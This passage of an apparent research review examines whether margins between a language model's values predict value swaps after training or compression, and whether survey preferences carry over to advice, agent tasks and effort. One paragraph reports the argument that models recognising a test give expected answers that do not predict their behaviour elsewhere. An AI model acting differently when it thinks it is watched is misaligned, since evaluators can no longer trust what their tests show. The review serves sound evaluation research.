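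This also limits a shortcut that Felicio proposes. She found that the share of flips was close to the total variation, the amount of probability that moves between options, with a median ratio of 1.05. In a forced choice between two values, total variation is the change in the choice probability. For rounding, Khan and Tiwari found a ratio of 0.92 on familiar questions but 1.83 on the public ones, probably because so many of those were close calls. If value margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the theory gives a ratio of about 2, so an average change of 3 percentage points in the choice probabilities would reverse about 6 per cent of pairs.

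Deleting the top eight of the small model's 28 layers had an effect much like case A. On the fitted line, a margin of 5.7, typical of familiar questions, fell to about 0.45, yet only 2.4 per cent of answers flipped. The margins shrank mostly because the scale fell, and a single temperature adjustment cut the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 55.5 to 3.6 percentage points.

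### Dividing the margin by the volatility

In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) come closest to testing the random-walk formula itself. They studied reward models, which score answers so that developers can train other models or choose among their answers. The margin is the difference between two answers' scores. They divided each margin by σ, the standard deviation of the changes that compression made to the margins. Here σ is the volatility, and the predicted chance of a flip is Φ(−margin/σ), the random-walk formula for one update without a trend.

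In 30 combinations of model and compression method, 89 to 100 per cent of flips occurred where the original margin was less than twice σ. The formula predicted too many flips in all 30, typically by 20 to 45 per cent.

The formula was less reliable for language models that compare two answers by replying "A" or "B", although this format is closer to the forced choices used to measure values. For one version of Qwen2.5-3B, the formula predicted that 23.6 per cent of choices would flip, but 37.6 per cent did. Some of those had margins of three to five times σ, where a normal distribution predicts almost no flips. Rare major updates could make a forecast for values wrong in the same way.

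Shewale and colleagues also compared the formula with a simpler method, which assumes that new questions flip at the same rate as a sample of 200 questions from the same test. The simple method missed the true rate by 1 percentage point on average, and the formula missed it by 2.4. On a different set of questions, the formula missed by about 1 point or less and the simple method by 3.4. For a fixed list of values, the share of pairs that swapped in past updates might therefore predict the total number of swaps better than the margins do. Evaluators would still need the margins to identify which pairs are at risk or to make a forecast for a new list.

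*QuantiBias* (2026) applies the same reasoning to safety. It found that compressed models still refused harmful requests but gave more biased open-ended answers. The paper argues that behaviours with narrow margins flip first, and that refusal of overtly harmful requests has a wide margin because alignment training directly reinforces it.

### Equal margins with unequal risks

A chemistry study provides evidence against relying on the margin alone. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained small neural networks, each on a different random resampling of the same data, to classify molecules and other materials, for example as toxic or non-toxic. Across nine data sets, two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but disagreed on 8.0 to 21.8 per cent of the test cases.

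The researchers then tried to predict which classifications would flip. One method used a single network's uncertainty, which is highest when its two classes are nearly tied. The other used how much retrained networks disagreed. The 10 per cent of cases with the most disagreement contained 25 to 60 per cent of all flips, compared with 21 to 47 per cent for the 10 per cent with the most uncertainty. Disagreement did better on every data set, by 1 to 13 percentage points.

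Part of that advantage may arise because the same networks seem to have supplied both the disagreement scores and the flips the researchers counted. With only one extra retraining, a practitioner who reviewed the 30 per cent of cases with the most disagreement would catch 48 to 83 per cent of flips, compared with 58 to 100 per cent when all ten networks supply the scores.

The result still fits the forecasting formula, because pairs with equal margins can differ in volatility. Retraining the model several times would show this difference, which a single survey can't.

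Averaging five networks trained on different resamplings of the data cut flips by 40 to 54 per cent, while averaging five trained on the same data from different random starting points did little on most of the data sets. This supports the suspicion that repeating a training run with new random seeds misses much of the volatility in a real update, though these networks were tiny and trained on at most a few thousand examples.

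A near-tie can also be easier to push in one direction than in the other. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) gave five model families forced moral choices. They repeated each choice once with a short cue favouring one option and once with a matching cue favouring the other. The cues moved the share of choices by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, while rerunning the original questions moved it by at most 2.5. Near an even split, a 12-point shift is about 0.5 in log-odds, nearly as much as honesty's lead of 0.60 over harm prevention.

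In two of the three sets of questions, about 40 per cent of the evenly split cases were significantly easier to push one way than the other. In the third set, of everyday conflicts between values, the figure was 9 per cent, but an even split is harder to interpret there because the two options aren't interchangeable. The size of the initial lean explained at most 17 per cent of the variation in this asymmetry. A margin of zero is therefore poor evidence that an update is equally likely to favour either value. The experiment changed the prompts rather than the models, so it doesn't show which way training would push a model.

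Stability under one kind of disturbance also doesn't guarantee stability under another. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested verdicts on 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum. Superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent range that changed without any edits. Retelling the story from another point of view changed 24.3 per cent. In more than a third of the conflicts, the verdict stayed the same under the superficial edits but flipped with the new point of view. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped most often, and these may have been the least settled.

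### From single answers to pairs of values

Token margins and value margins are both differences in log-odds. But most of Felicio's token choices were between ways of continuing a text, and compression disturbs a model more evenly than training on examples of good conduct would. The survey answers are about subjects closer to values, and they changed through real training, but their agreement score doesn't measure how strong each preference is.

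These studies also count changes in single answers, while whether two values swap rank depends on the total across many answers. Suppose the invented model chooses honesty over harm prevention in 129 of 200 dilemmas, and an update flips one in ten of the answers favoring each value. Honesty loses 13 dilemmas and gains 7, so it now wins 123. Those 20 flips lower the margin only from 0.60 to 0.47. The two values would swap rank only if the update gave harm prevention a net gain of at least 30 dilemmas.

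There seems to be no published study that fits margins between values at one date and checks which pairs have swapped by the next. The GPT-4o scores in *Value Portrait* allow a rough check, although they are average ratings rather than fitted margins. Three pairs swapped between May and November 2024, with May leads of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.21. Over all 45 pairs, the May lead predicts swaps with an AUROC of 0.88, largely because values far apart in the order stayed far apart. Over the nine adjacent pairs the AUROC is 0.47, no better than guessing, and the pair with the widest lead was among those that swapped. Three swaps are too few to settle the question, but the difference between the two AUROCs shows why a proper test should report adjacent pairs separately.

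Such a test would also need to allow for false swaps caused by sampling error. These are most common at small margins, so small margins would seem to flip more often than large ones even without an update. Surveying the old model twice would show how many false swaps to expect.

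## Whether the size of a margin predicts conduct outside the test

A forecast that honesty will lose first place matters only if the order of values affects what the model does for its users. A margin of 0.60 describes survey answers, and the same model may behave differently when it gives advice or operates software. Experiments so far suggest that survey preferences carry over well to similar choices, less reliably to new formats, and hardly at all to the quality of a model's work.

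### From single answers to long conversations

Tim's value rankings come from one reply to each of 43,960 chat questions. Each question lets a model express two values, and an automatic grader scores how strongly the reply expresses each one. The fitted utilities predicted 62 to 88 per cent of held-out comparisons, depending on the model, so for some models they predict poorly even on more questions of the same kind.

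Tim tested four higher-accuracy models in longer conversations, using Anthropic's auditing tool Petri. In Petri, one language model talks to the tested model over several turns, and a grader scores the tested model from 1 to 10 on each of the two values. In all four models, the value with the higher utility also scored higher in Petri more often than chance.

Agreement was weakest for GPT-4.1-mini, probably because its tested pairs had smaller margins. For example, its utility for "dramatic craft" was 1.71 and its utility for "narrative restraint" was −0.02, a margin of 1.73. Grok-4's utilities for the same values were 3.69 and −3.41, a margin of 7.10. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these margins to choice probabilities of 85 and 99.9 per cent. Grok-4's margin may be larger partly because the model chooses more decisively overall, which would stretch its utility scale.

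The test was small, with 20 pairs of values and four conversations for each, and guessing would get 14 or more of the 20 pairs right about 6 per cent of the time. The pairs were also chosen because the models had strong preferences between them. Even GPT-4.1-mini's margin of 1.73 is nearly three times honesty's original lead over harm prevention in the invented example. The results support Tim's conclusion that a large gap probably holds in many situations if the utilities also predict held-out answers well. They don't show whether a model with a margin of 0.60 behaves differently from one with a margin of 0.05.

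In a comparison closer to that question, Tim checked whether the model with the larger margin between two values also showed the larger difference in Petri scores. This worked for some pairs of models but not others, and it worked better when the margins were further apart. Two versions of one model would often have closer margins than models from different companies, so the method might work less well on an ordinary update.

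### The same conflict in a different format

ConflictScope, by Liu and colleagues, presents the same conflict between values in two formats. In one scenario, a 74-year-old woman in a nursing home has advanced pancreatic cancer but believes that medication will cure her. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to tell her the prognosis. The harmless action is to suggest ways to keep the mother comfortable without discussing the prognosis, and the honest one is to advise telling her everything. In the multiple-choice version, the model picks one of the two actions. In the open version, another language model writes the daughter's message and the tested model replies in its own words.

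Models favour harmlessness less and user autonomy more in the open version, so a multiple-choice survey can overstate how much they favour harmlessness over autonomy in real conversations.

If the difference between formats stayed constant, a survey could correctly measure how much a margin changed between two dates but get the order of the values in conversation wrong. Suppose honesty's margin over harm prevention is always 0.40 lower in conversation than in multiple choice. When the survey margin falls from 0.60 to 0.05, the conversational margin falls from 0.20 to −0.35. Honesty is then still slightly ahead in the survey, but harm prevention already ranks higher in conversation.

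*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related comparison. Ten models answered a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's ten values and then responded to concrete conflicts between those values, such as mass surveillance to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o scored the replies on a six-point scale. Relative to each model's average, benevolence rose by 0.64 in the concrete conflicts and universalism fell by 0.53, so the gap between them changed by 1.17 points. Tradition rose by 0.78, and conformity fell by 0.99. These are differences in ratings, not log-odds. The conflicts also covered different subjects from the questionnaire, so format alone may not explain the shifts.

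People show a similar mismatch. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared questionnaire scores with choices in scenarios based on Reddit posts, where each of four possible actions served a different value. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.32 for ten language models and 0.41 for 47 people. Rewording the prompts changed the models' questionnaire scores by about 9 per cent on average but their scenario choices by 2.5 per cent, which is a reason to fit margins to scenarios.

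Weak preferences account for part of the mismatch. Mahajan and colleagues asked models which of two values mattered more and compared the resulting ranking with one based on forced choices in dilemmas. The rankings agreed much better when the abstract question also allowed neutral answers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to 0.7. A model's stated preferences therefore predict its decisions in dilemmas better when it could have declined to choose. This suggests that preferences with wide margins are more likely than near-ties to hold in other settings, although the experiment compared rankings and did not fit margins.

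*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared models' priorities on multiple-choice questions with their priorities as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. The priorities differed sharply, even though the questions and tasks were built from the same items. The study also varied the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. Conformity ranked seventh among Claude Sonnet 4.6's values in a basic harness and second in one called OpenClaw. This move is larger than most of those Trhlik and colleagues found between task contexts.

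The effect of the harness also depended on the model. OpenClaw raised the conformity score by 2.62 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.12 for GPT-5.4 and 0.58 for Kimi K2.5. Another harness, Codex, lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness and raised Kimi's. It is therefore risky to assume that the difference stays constant at 0.40, as in the example above. An update could change how a model responds to a harness without changing its survey margins, or the reverse.

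### Preferences that do not act as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman asked whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They had seven models choose between outcomes in four groups: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals, and enacting policies. They fitted Thurstone utilities to each model's choices within each group. These predicted 94 per cent of held-out choices on average, and never less than 88 per cent.

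The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged the two entries without seeing which outcome each would fund.

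Excluding ties, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48.7 to 53.6). Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects.

| Change to the prompt | How often the entry written with the change won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
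| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The size of the utility gap made little difference either. Each extra unit multiplied the odds of winning by an estimated 1.03, with an interval of 0.93 to 1.14. The gaps ranged from 0.31 to 4.23. If the narrowest gap gave an even split, the win rate at the widest would be about 53 per cent using the estimate and about 63 per cent using the top of the interval. The experiment therefore rules out a strong effect but not a modest one.

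The win rate was highest, at 57.3 per cent, in the tenth of pairs with the widest gaps. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman attributes a positive result at the widest gaps entirely to the policies. The models seemed to write worse for policies they disliked rather than better for those they favoured.

Zhou and Ackerman tested several other explanations. The appeal for effort raised quality, so the models had room to improve, but preferred outcomes produced no better work than the same baseline. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays did not help. A reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes changed the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that their reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the utilities describe consistent choices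 but not desires that motivate behaviour.

This conclusion is narrow. A conscientious translator might strongly prefer one charity to another and still translate equally well for both. Someone who relies on a model's honesty needs to know whether it will tell the truth when honesty conflicts with something else, and the competition involved no such conflict.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' preferences predict their advice and effort. They measured five models' preferences among 72 possible donation recipients, then asked the models in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should support. The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused to advise more often when asked about recipients they preferred less.

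Effort showed no such pattern. On a reading test where correct answers would earn money for a recipient, two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. One of the two that did better scored 88.9 per cent for its least preferred recipients and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred. Preferences made no detectable difference on harder tasks with software tools, although that test was too small to detect a weak effect.

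The advice result is less impressive than its correlations suggest, because asking which recipient a user should support is close to asking which one the model prefers. A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a narrower margin leads to more evenly divided advice. Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect on performance. Training models to be helpful may suppress their preferences during a task, and if so, the preferences could reappear in more ambiguous situations. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, which produce consistent rankings but have little influence on action.

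### What a margin might measure

The most natural reading of a margin is that it measures how strongly a model prefers one value to another. If so, a fall from 0.60 to 0.05 means that the model will now give up honesty for a smaller benefit on the other side, and the change should appear wherever the two values conflict. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* gives this reading some support. It reports a pattern of internal activity that tracks a model's choices between tasks as its prompts and situations change, so one internal quantity could influence choices in many settings. The large differences between formats and harnesses count against this reading, unless each setting also strongly influences the model's choices.

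A margin could instead measure how consistently a value wins across scenarios. This is nearly true by definition when researchers pose thousands of different dilemmas once each at temperature zero, as Chiu and colleagues did. Suppose honesty's wins over harm prevention fall from 129 to 103 out of 200 such dilemmas, which lowers the margin from 0.60 to 0.06. All 26 lost dilemmas might concern medical advice, and the model could be as honest as before about money or software. Researchers would need to list the dilemmas that flipped, because the margin alone doesn't show which users the change affects.

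The margin may also reflect the model's confidence about which answer the tester expects. *Stated Values, Revealed Habits*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that when a model recognises a test, it gives more "correct" answers, and these stop predicting its behaviour elsewhere. The margin could therefore narrow simply because the expected answer has become less obvious to the model, even if its conduct hasn't changed. It could also widen because the model has become better at recognising tests.

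*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a hint of this. It used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the outcomes of the final rounds of economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own payoffs, and the models may well have known what answers were expected about self-interest. But the games also differed from the questions in other ways, which could also explain the errors.

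When margins are fitted to many different dilemmas, the safest reading is that their size reflects how consistently the model favors one value over another across scenarios. This reading requires no assumption about what the model wants, and it fits the finding that preferences predict similar choices better than they predict effort. Under this reading, a narrowing margin for honesty can show only that the model now chooses honesty less often in conflicts like those in the survey.

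Researchers can test the other two readings directly. If the margin measures strength of preference, then as the harm at stake gradually increases, the newer model should switch from honesty to harm prevention at a lower level of harm than the older one, even in dilemmas where both initially choose honesty. If the margin measures the model's confidence about which answer is expected, the difference between the models should shrink or disappear when the same conflicts arise in ordinary-looking conversations.

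Such conversations are affordable for one important pair of values. Tim's Petri runs cost about $150 for at least 80 conversations, or at most $1.90 each. Detecting the fall from 0.60 to 0.05 takes about 220 independent choices per version. If each conversation counts as one choice for whichever value scores higher, testing both versions would cost no more than about $830 at that rate.
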